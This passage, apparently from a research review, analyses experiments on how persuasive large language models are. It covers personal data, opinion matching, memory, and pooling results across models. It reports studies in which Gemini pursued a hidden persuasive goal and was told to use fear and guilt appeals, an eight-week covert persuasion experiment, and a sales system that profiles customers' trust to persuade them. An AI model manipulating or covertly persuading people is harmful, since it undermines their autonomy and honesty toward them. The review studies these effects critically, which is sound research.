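*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) also found no advantage for political messages tailored by GPT-4. Giving the model more user attributes, or different ones, did not change the result. One explanation they suggest is that GPT-4 misjudges what particular groups believe, so it tailors its messages to stereotypes. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), addressed to two of the researchers behind the personality messages, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed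 that their result doesn't rule out personalisation working. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and thought later experiments might find a benefit.

Tailoring didn't clearly help outside politics either. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the neutral assistant with untailored explanations was the most persuasive of the four.

### Why the results look so different

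Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. The 81.2% combines the advantage of GPT-4 over a human with the advantage of having data. When GPT-4 with data is compared with GPT-4 without it, the interval runs from a slight loss to a very large gain. A gain of 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 100 would raise the odds of agreement by only a few per cent, so the debate experiment is compatible with the British result.

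Small experiments also can't detect an effect of that size. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between opinions before and after, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × 2.8² × 25² × (1 − 0.8²) / 0.43² ≈ 19,000

That makes about 38,000 people in total. Detecting a gain of 1 pp would take about 7,000. An experiment with a few hundred people per group will therefore usually fail to detect a small benefit from personalisation.

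The amount of data probably doesn't explain the remaining differences. The British chatbots had more information about each person than GPT-4 had in the debates, including the person's own reasons, but gained little from it. The kind of data could still matter. Matz and colleagues used psychological profiles, while most of the political experiments used demographic facts and political views. No experiment described here compared how much opinions changed when a chatbot had personality data and when it didn't.

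The choice of model doesn't explain much either. The debates, the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, and those by Hackenburg and Margetts all used GPT-4, though perhaps different versions of it. The British experiments included models as recent as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. None of these studies tested the models of late 2026, which may be better at working out which argument suits a particular person.

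There is little evidence on which topics personal data helps with. Salvi and colleagues divided their 30 propositions by how strongly people felt about them. GPT-4 with personal data significantly outperformed human opponents on propositions that aroused weak or moderate opinions, but not on those that aroused strong ones. However, the estimate for strong opinions was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%, so the advantage may be just as large there. These figures also compare GPT-4 with humans, so they don't isolate the effect of personal data on any topic.

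The length of replies might matter more. Knowing the person could help a model choose its argument when it can write only one or two sentences, whereas a chatbot that makes twenty factual claims in a conversation can cover most of what might persuade anybody. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and without personal data, and they suspect that the data influenced which points it raised. Researchers could test whether length matters by independently varying whether a model receives personal data and whether its replies are short or long. If this explanation is right, the data should help more when replies are short.

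### Matching the user's personality and opinions

Researchers can also make a chatbot resemble the user, on the theory that people like and trust those who are similar to them. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested this with GPT-5-chat and 1,000 people in the UK in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, first circulated in November 2025 as "Bytes of a Feather". Participants spent three to five minutes discussing one of five topics with the chatbot, such as higher taxes for the rich or experiments on animals. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot an extroverted or introverted personality and a position for or against the proposition.

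People clearly preferred a chatbot that shared their opinion. They rated it as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with it. Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's brought no such benefit. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did, perhaps because neither the user nor the chatbot kept the conversation going. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted chatbot about equally.

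Opinion change showed a different pattern. The extroverted and introverted chatbots moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for by almost the same amount (0.198 and 0.200 points on a five-point scale, or about 5 points out of 100), and matching the chatbot's personality to the user's made no detectable difference. People changed their opinions more when the chatbot disagreed with them, although they rated the chatbot that agreed with them as more persuasive.

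The average of 5 points is a reasonable estimate of persuasion even without a control group, because the chatbot argued for each side equally often and any general drift in opinion would cancel out. The difference between people who already agreed with the chatbot and those who disagreed is much less certain. Opinion change varied by 0.19 points for each point of starting opinion when the chatbot argued in favour, and by 0.10 when it argued against. Regression to the mean alone would produce slopes of this size if people's answers before and after the conversation correlated at 0.8 to 0.9, which is plausible for questions asked a few minutes apart. Ceiling effects may also have contributed, though Eder and colleagues note that only 3% of participants were at the end of the scale.

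A much smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 33% for one that always agreed and 31% for a balanced one. The experiment had only 83 participants, and the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots was not statistically significant.

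Neither experiment tests the most worrying use of matched opinions, in which a chatbot gains someone's trust by agreeing with them on several subjects and then argues against them on another. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with them on one topic, then having the same chatbot argue an identical case to everyone on a second. The higher trust ratings that Eder and colleagues found make such an effect plausible, but trust ratings have predicted persuasion poorly elsewhere.

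### Memory of earlier conversations

Many chatbots now remember what users told them in earlier conversations. This gives them information about the user that is often more personal than questionnaire answers, and it may also make the chatbot feel familiar. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have randomly switched this memory on or off and measured the effect on people's opinions.

*Tailored to you* comes closest to testing whether fitting the message to the user helps. It compared relationship-advice chatbots that remembered earlier conversations, had the user's questionnaire answers, or had neither. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot. Over the five days, the amount of personal information people shared rose faster with the chatbot that had memory than with the others, which would give a persuasive chatbot more information to use.

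At the end, the researchers measured reliance with a task in which the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People who had used the chatbot with memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones (0.48 more, SE 0.22), but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Accepting a sensible use for a household object is also very different from changing a political opinion.

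Velez and colleagues did measure opinions over a long period. Before their eight weeks of covert persuasion, they asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, and all participants used the new service for four weeks. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. But every group had both the imported preferences and the weeks of practice, so the experiment shows the effect of persuasion by a familiar chatbot, not how much familiarity or personal data contributed.

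Developers are already building systems that remember users in order to persuade them. *MERIT* (2026) describes one that sells insurance. It records each customer's trust, price sensitivity and readiness to decide, along with the concessions made in earlier negotiations. To learn which approaches work on which customers, the system has GPT-5 compare three possible replies and explain why the best one is persuasive. GPT-5's judgement cannot replace measuring real customers' decisions, for the same reason that users' own ratings cannot.

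In a direct test, participants would all use the same chatbot for several weeks, and it would then argue for a policy. For a random half of them, the chatbot would have access to its memories during the argument. A separate control group would discuss something else. Both halves would be equally familiar with the chatbot, so the difference between them would show the effect of the remembered information. To measure the effect of familiarity as well, the researchers would need another group who first used the chatbot on the day of the argument.

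## Deciding when results can be pooled across models

Researchers often combine results from several models and report one figure for "AI". Pooling makes the estimate more precise, because it uses every conversation, and it stops readers from making too much of small gaps between models. But it also hides real gaps. In the second American experiment by Chen and colleagues, the information prompt slightly reduced persuasion on average, although it made Claude and Grok more persuasive and reduced GPT-5's persuasive effect by almost half. Whether an average is a sound summary depends on how much the models differ and on the question the reader wants answered.

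### A referee's request for more models

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in national elections. Their first draft covered only the United States. In one experiment, 2,306 people discussed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump with a system that combined GPT-4o with a model from the search company Perplexity. In another, about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

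In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, one referee wrote that a thorough comparison of models "seems important if the goal is to generalize to LLMs as a class". The researchers responded with new experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned Canadians to a GPT, DeepSeek or Llama model and Poles to a GPT or DeepSeek model. The results tables list only these model families, not the versions. The researchers told the referee that they had found no significant variation in persuasiveness across the models, which suggested that their key results did not depend on the model.

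Their effects are on a different scale from most of those in earlier sections. Participants placed themselves between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, and every chatbot backed one candidate or the other, so there was no neutral control group. The effect is the gap in final answers between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other, so it combines movement in both directions. With the standard prompt in Canada, people moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney when the chatbot backed him and 5.2 towards Pierre Poilievre when it backed Poilievre, and the gap was 10.0. Halving the gap gives a rough equivalent of an effect measured against a control group.

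The table gives the gap for each model with the standard prompt. The figures for DeepSeek and Llama were calculated from the published differences and standard errors.

| Country and model | Gap between the two sides, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, GPT | 11.0 | 6.7 to 15.3 |
| Canada, DeepSeek | 10.6 | 5.8 to 15.4 |
| Canada, Llama | 8.6 | 4.3 to 12.9 |
| Poland, GPT | 7.6 | 3.1 to 12.0 |
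| Poland, DeepSeek | 11.3 | 7.0 to 15.6 |

All five intervals are well above zero. In that sense, the researchers answered the referee, because this is good evidence that the basic finding (a short conversation can change how people feel about a candidate) does not depend on one company's model.

### What the null result can rule out

The same data say much less about whether the models were equally persuasive. In Canada, DeepSeek's gap was 0.4 points smaller than GPT's, with an interval from −6.8 to 6.0, and Llama's was 2.4 points smaller (−8.5 to 3.7). In Poland, DeepSeek's was 3.7 points larger than GPT's (−2.5 to 10.0). The standard errors of these differences are all a little over 3 points, because only about 130 people talked to each model on each side. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the experiment needed a true one of about:

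2.8 × 3.2 ≈ 9 points

That is almost as large as the whole effect, so the experiments could reliably detect a model that hardly persuaded anyone, or one that persuaded almost twice as well as the others, but few smaller differences.

The two versions of GPT-4o in the British experiments differed by 3.15 pp, which would be about 6.3 points on the two-sided scale. Three of the four relevant limits for GPT and DeepSeek are close to or beyond that figure, as is Llama's lower limit. The Canadian and Polish results are therefore compatible with differences between models as large as those in bigger experiments.

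Combining the two countries helps a little. If the GPT and DeepSeek models were the same in both, DeepSeek's gap was larger by a weighted average of 1.7 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 6.2. Halving that interval puts DeepSeek between about 1.4 pp worse than GPT and 3.1 pp better. This rules out a large advantage for GPT but not a useful one for DeepSeek.

The Polish table also shows a significant difference between the models that the reply to the referee does not mention. The models differed in which people they moved, not in how far they moved the average person. Among people who started one standard deviation closer to Rafał Trzaskowski than average, the estimates imply a gap of about 1 point for GPT and 13 for DeepSeek. Among people equally far towards his opponent, Karol Nawrocki, they imply 14 for GPT and 10 for DeepSeek. This pattern has a p-value of 0.032, but it may well be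 due to chance, since the researchers estimated many interactions and the corresponding one in Canada was half the size and not significant. Still, two models with the same average effect could persuade different voters.

### Accuracy across twelve models

Lin and colleagues could not rerun the Harris and Trump conversations with other models, so they tested accuracy instead. They had 12 other models write a first reply to each of 400 participants' opening texts. A Perplexity model with web access then rated the accuracy of every reply from 0 to 100.

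Average accuracy varied too much across models for a single figure to describe both the highest and the lowest scorers. The averages ranged from 62 for Qwen2.5-72B to 38 for Llama 3.3 70B, with DeepSeek-V3 at 59, GPT-4 Turbo at 58, GPT-4o at 54 and Mistral Nemo at 40. The system in the original experiment, which could search the web, scored 66.

For every model, replies in favour of Trump were less accurate than replies in favour of Harris, by an estimated 48.7 points across the models. The direction of this difference therefore generalises across these models, but the level of accuracy does not. Readers can pool the 12 models to check whether the original finding was a quirk of one system, but not to judge how far to trust a particular chatbot.

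The tests found differences between models in accuracy but not in persuasiveness, but the accuracy test was much more likely to detect a difference. All 12 models answered the same 400 people, and nobody's opinion had to change, so the accuracy comparison avoided most of the chance variation that makes persuasion hard to measure. Equally precise data on persuasion might have shown differences there too.

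The ranking also doesn't carry over to full conversations. In the Canadian experiment, GPT's statements averaged 81.0 for accuracy, while DeepSeek's scored 2.4 points lower than GPT's and Llama's 1.4 points higher. In the 12-model test, Llama 3.3 70B scored 21 points lower than DeepSeek-V3. The Canadian experiment may have used a different Llama version, and the candidates were different. The 12-model test also covered only first replies, which were the least accurate part of the conversation in the American experiment, where accuracy rose by 5.6 points with each further turn. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the model version, task and stage of conversation for which it was measured.

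### Differences between elections and prompts

Results varied more by election than by model. The gap between the two sides was 2.9 points in the American presidential race (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7), 10.0 in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). The researchers told the referees that the Polish effect was two to three times the American one, but by these figures the Polish and Canadian effects are both about 3.5 times as large.

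The researchers suggest that more facts made less difference because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The Massachusetts experiment fits this explanation. Among people without extreme views on psychedelics, those who heard the case for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against (17.0 to 28.5). That is about eight times the presidential effect, in the same country. The contrast between 2.9 and 10 therefore need not reflect a difference between Americans and other people. People can't be randomly assigned to elections, so the contrast could also reflect the timing or the AI system, which was not the same in all the experiments.

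An average of these results would depend mostly on how many experiments the researchers happened to run in each place. The researchers warn in the *Peer Review File* against generalising broadly from American presidential politics.

The effect also depended on the prompt. In Canada, forbidding the chatbot to use facts and evidence narrowed the gap from 10.0 to 4.2 points, a reduction of 5.9 points (interval 2.5 to 9.3). In Poland, the same restriction narrowed it from 9.9 to 2.2. These are large reductions, but the prompt also ruled out rationality, critical thinking and alternative explanations, and a referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". The result shows that a chatbot is much less persuasive without reasons and evidence, but not how much each fact contributes.

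Two other changes in Poland had no significant effect. Telling the chatbot to use broadly appealing arguments instead of personalised ones changed the gap by −1.6 points (−6.0 to 2.9), and removing all advice on how to persuade changed it by −1.8 (−6.3 to 2.7). The researchers treat the second result as evidence that their instructions did not matter, and report a Bayes factor of 23.8 in favour of no difference. But a Bayes factor depends on the size of the difference assumed under the alternative hypothesis, and the interval is still consistent with the advice accounting for more than half of the effect. As with the models, the experiment can show that the chatbot still persuades without the advice, but not that it persuades equally well.

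### The average and the next model

A confidence interval around an average describes the average. Someone who wants to know how persuasive an untested model will be needs a prediction interval, which also allows for the differences between models. It uses τ (tau), the standard deviation of the models' true effects:

Prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer models. In a common version of the formula, t is 4.30 for four models, 2.31 for ten and close to 2 for a hundred.

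In an invented example, researchers test ten models and find an average persuasive effect of 9 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The models' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points.

95% confidence interval: 9 ± 1.96 × 0.7, or 7.6 to 10.4 pp

95% prediction interval: 9 ± 2.31 × √(2² + 0.7²), or 4.1 to 13.9 pp

The ten models give a fairly precise estimate of the average, but an eleventh might be less than half as persuasive as that average, or 1.5 times as persuasive. Testing more models would not remove this uncertainty, because the models really do differ. With a hundred models and a standard error of 0.2, the confidence interval for the average would shrink to 8.6 to 9.4, but the prediction interval for a new model would still run from about 5 to 13.

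Real comparisons usually include far fewer models. The four commercial models in the third British experiment had an average effect of 10.0 pp, with a standard deviation of 1.4 pp between models. If all of that spread reflects real differences between models, the prediction interval runs from about 3 to 17 pp. Four models are too few to estimate reliably how much models vary, so the interval uses a large multiplier.

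Even this wide interval relies on the next model being a random draw from the same population as the others. A new release is more likely to differ systematically from its predecessors, for instance because the company has changed its post-training. Analysts also have some choice over which models to include in the population. The ten open models with identical post-training in the first British experiment had an average effect of 5.2 pp, but leaving out the three smallest, which few people would use as chatbots, raises the average to 6.5 pp.

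### A meta-analysis of twelve estimates

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Each estimate compared a language model with human persuaders, so an estimate of zero means that the two were equally persuasive, not that the model failed to persuade.

The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. This suggests that AI and people are about equally persuasive overall, but the results varied substantially. An estimated 76% of the variation between them was not due to chance (I² = 76%).

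The published text gives no prediction interval, but a rough one follows from these figures if the 12 estimates had similar weights:

SE = (0.093 + 0.048) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.036

τ ≈ √(0.76 × 12 × 0.036²) ≈ 0.11

0.02 ± 2.23 × √(0.11² + 0.036²), or about −0.24 to 0.28

On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, a new comparison of this kind could find the model anywhere from 6 points behind the human persuaders to 7 points ahead. "No difference on average" is therefore accurate but almost useless for predicting a new result. The interval also reflects differences in topic, format and the skill of the human persuaders, as well as differences between models.

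To find the source of the variation, Hölbling and colleagues then sorted the models into three groups: GPT-3 with GPT-3.5; GPT-4 with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.60). Compared with the GPT-4 group, the estimate for Claude was −0.10, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.10. On the same 0 to 100 scale, Claude could be anywhere from 7.5 points worse to 2.5 points better.

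Putting GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in one category also treats them as interchangeable, but even two versions of GPT-4o differed clearly in Britain. The list of included studies shows plain GPT-4 for all four estimates in that category, so the result is not evidence about GPT-4o.

When the researchers analysed model group, topic and conversation format together, the three factors explained 82% of the variation between studies, and I² fell to 36%. The differences between models also became significant. Relative to humans, Claude was 0.24 standard deviations less persuasive than GPT-4, and the GPT-3 group was 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive than GPT-4. Single messages did 0.49 standard deviations worse than conversations.

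The GPT-3 result is a warning sign, since it would be odd if the oldest and weakest models were the most persuasive relative to people. The mix of studies may explain it. All five GPT-3 estimates come from single written messages, and all three Claude estimates come from conversations. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its two conversations were about politics and its two single messages were stories about health. The analysis therefore has to separate the effects of model, format and topic with almost no studies that vary only one of them. It also fits six numbers to 12 data points, which makes it easy to explain a high percentage of the variation. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their statistical model may be overfitted.

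Neither analysis settles whether models differ in persuasiveness. The first had too little data to detect a difference, and a larger meta-analysis would help with that. The second had too little data to attribute any difference to the models themselves, which would require experiments that randomly assign people to models and keep everything else the same.

### One model across topics and countries

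Results can also vary widely for the same model. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt.

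The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched, in per cent, calculated from the published counts.

| Topic | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Investment | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health supplements | 46 | 41 | 55 |

Without instructions to manipulate, Gemini beat the cards by 14 percentage points on policy and 27 on investments, but trailed them by 6 on supplements. The average is a 12-point lead, which does not reflect how much the results differ by topic. The deficit on supplements is not statistically significant for people who switched sides, but it is for people who already leaned towards the chatbot's side. In that group, 50% became much more convinced after talking to Gemini, compared with 58% after reading the cards.

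Part of this variation comes from the cards, which were more persuasive for supplements than for the other topics. Akbulut and colleagues presented the supplement cards as focus group reviews, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions or search results used for the other topics. The rest may come from Gemini itself. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable about supplements, and the researchers suspect that its safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, another company's model with different safeguards might show a different pattern across topics, and Gemini's results could not be used in place of results for that model.

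The differences between countries look even more consistent. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 were statistically significant. In the policy and health experiments, Indians were less likely to become more convinced but more likely to commit to an action, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

However, these comparisons don't measure differences in persuasion, because the researchers combined the people who had talked to Gemini with those who had read the cards. A country could therefore stand out only because people there sign more petitions, whatever they have read. To show that Gemini is more persuasive in India, the researchers would have to compare its lead over the cards across countries. The policies, funds and bonuses also varied by country. The results are a good reason not to assume that British or American findings apply in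 India, but they don't show how large the error would be.

### Laboratory effects and ordinary use

Almost all of these figures come from people paid by researchers to talk to a chatbot. During 2026, researchers disagreed about how much such effects matter outside the laboratory. One reason for doubt is who takes part. Vargiu and Nai (2025), two of the referees, point out in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that in real politics people often choose whether to talk to a persuasive chatbot, hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Lin and colleagues accept that campaigns would struggle to get voters to start a conversation, especially supporters of the other side, whose views shifted the most.

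The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues supports these doubts, because covert arguments about basic income in everyday chats changed opinions only about a tenth as much as a single open conversation did.

Vargiu and Nai note, however, that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than a percentage point, which is less than the effects in these experiments. Lin and colleagues found their effects during real campaigns, among people who were already hearing from both sides. They argue that such chatbots could meaningfully influence elections if campaigns used them on a large scale. Chatbots have also increased petition signatures and donations in Britain, though researchers paid people to have those conversations.

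How long the effects last is uncertain. Lin and colleagues recontacted their American participants more than a month later and estimated, by correlating people's early and later changes, that about a third of each person's initial change remained. In a direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups, about a quarter of the original effect remained, and it was no longer statistically significant. That is about 0.7 of the original 2.9 points, too small for an experiment of that size to detect reliably.

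Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides specify what they are estimating. The effect on a whole electorate is roughly:

Share of people who have the conversation × effect on those people

In a hypothetical election where 5% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 5 points, the average voter would move by 0.25 points. A large effect in an experiment can therefore be consistent with a small effect on a population. Competition between campaigns would reduce the overall effect further. In Canada, the chatbots moved people by 4.6 points in one direction and 5.2 in the other. If both campaigns had reached equal numbers of similar voters, the average shift among those voters would have been only 0.3 points, even though many of them would have changed their views.

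Experiments on conversations estimate the second factor well but don't measure the first. The sceptics are right that a laboratory effect shouldn't be treated as an election forecast. But the eight-week experiment tested only one subject and one way of raising it, so it can't show that other uses, such as consulting a chatbot about how to vote, would have equally little effect.

The case for treating models as interchangeable is also weaker in ordinary use, where people usually know which chatbot they are using. In their referee report, Vargiu and Nai suggested that people who dislike Elon Musk would react badly to any argument from Grok. Two models that have equal effects when users don't know which is which could therefore have different effects under their own names. They would also reach different people, since users choose their chatbot.

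### A test before pooling

A simple check is to replace the average with each model's result and see whether the conclusion still holds. The claim that current chatbots can change people's opinions usually holds. Even the least persuasive of the five model and country combinations in the table from Canada and Poland had a gap of 7.6 points, and every commercial model in the British experiments had a clear effect. The claim that asking for facts makes chatbots more persuasive does not hold for GPT-5.

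The check needs reasonably precise results for each model. If every interval is wide, the conclusion may pass only because the results are too imprecise to show that it fails. The table applies the same idea to common questions.

| Question | Does a pooled average answer it? | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can current chatbots persuade people at all? | Yes | The average, and each model's own effect |
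| Which product is the most persuasive? | No | Differences between models in one randomised experiment |
| How persuasive will a new version be? | No | A prediction interval at first, then a test of that version |
| How accurate is a chatbot when it persuades? | No | Fact-checks for that version, prompt and topic |
| How often does a chatbot refuse to persuade? | No | A count for each version and topic |

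Averaging across models is most clearly misleading when some models refuse. If three models always agree to argue for a policy and a fourth always declines, the average refusal rate is 25%, which is wrong for all four. The average persuasive effect would also mislead, because it would combine three models that argue with one that doesn't. A useful report includes each model's refusal rate and whether the persuasive effect counts conversations in which the model declined.
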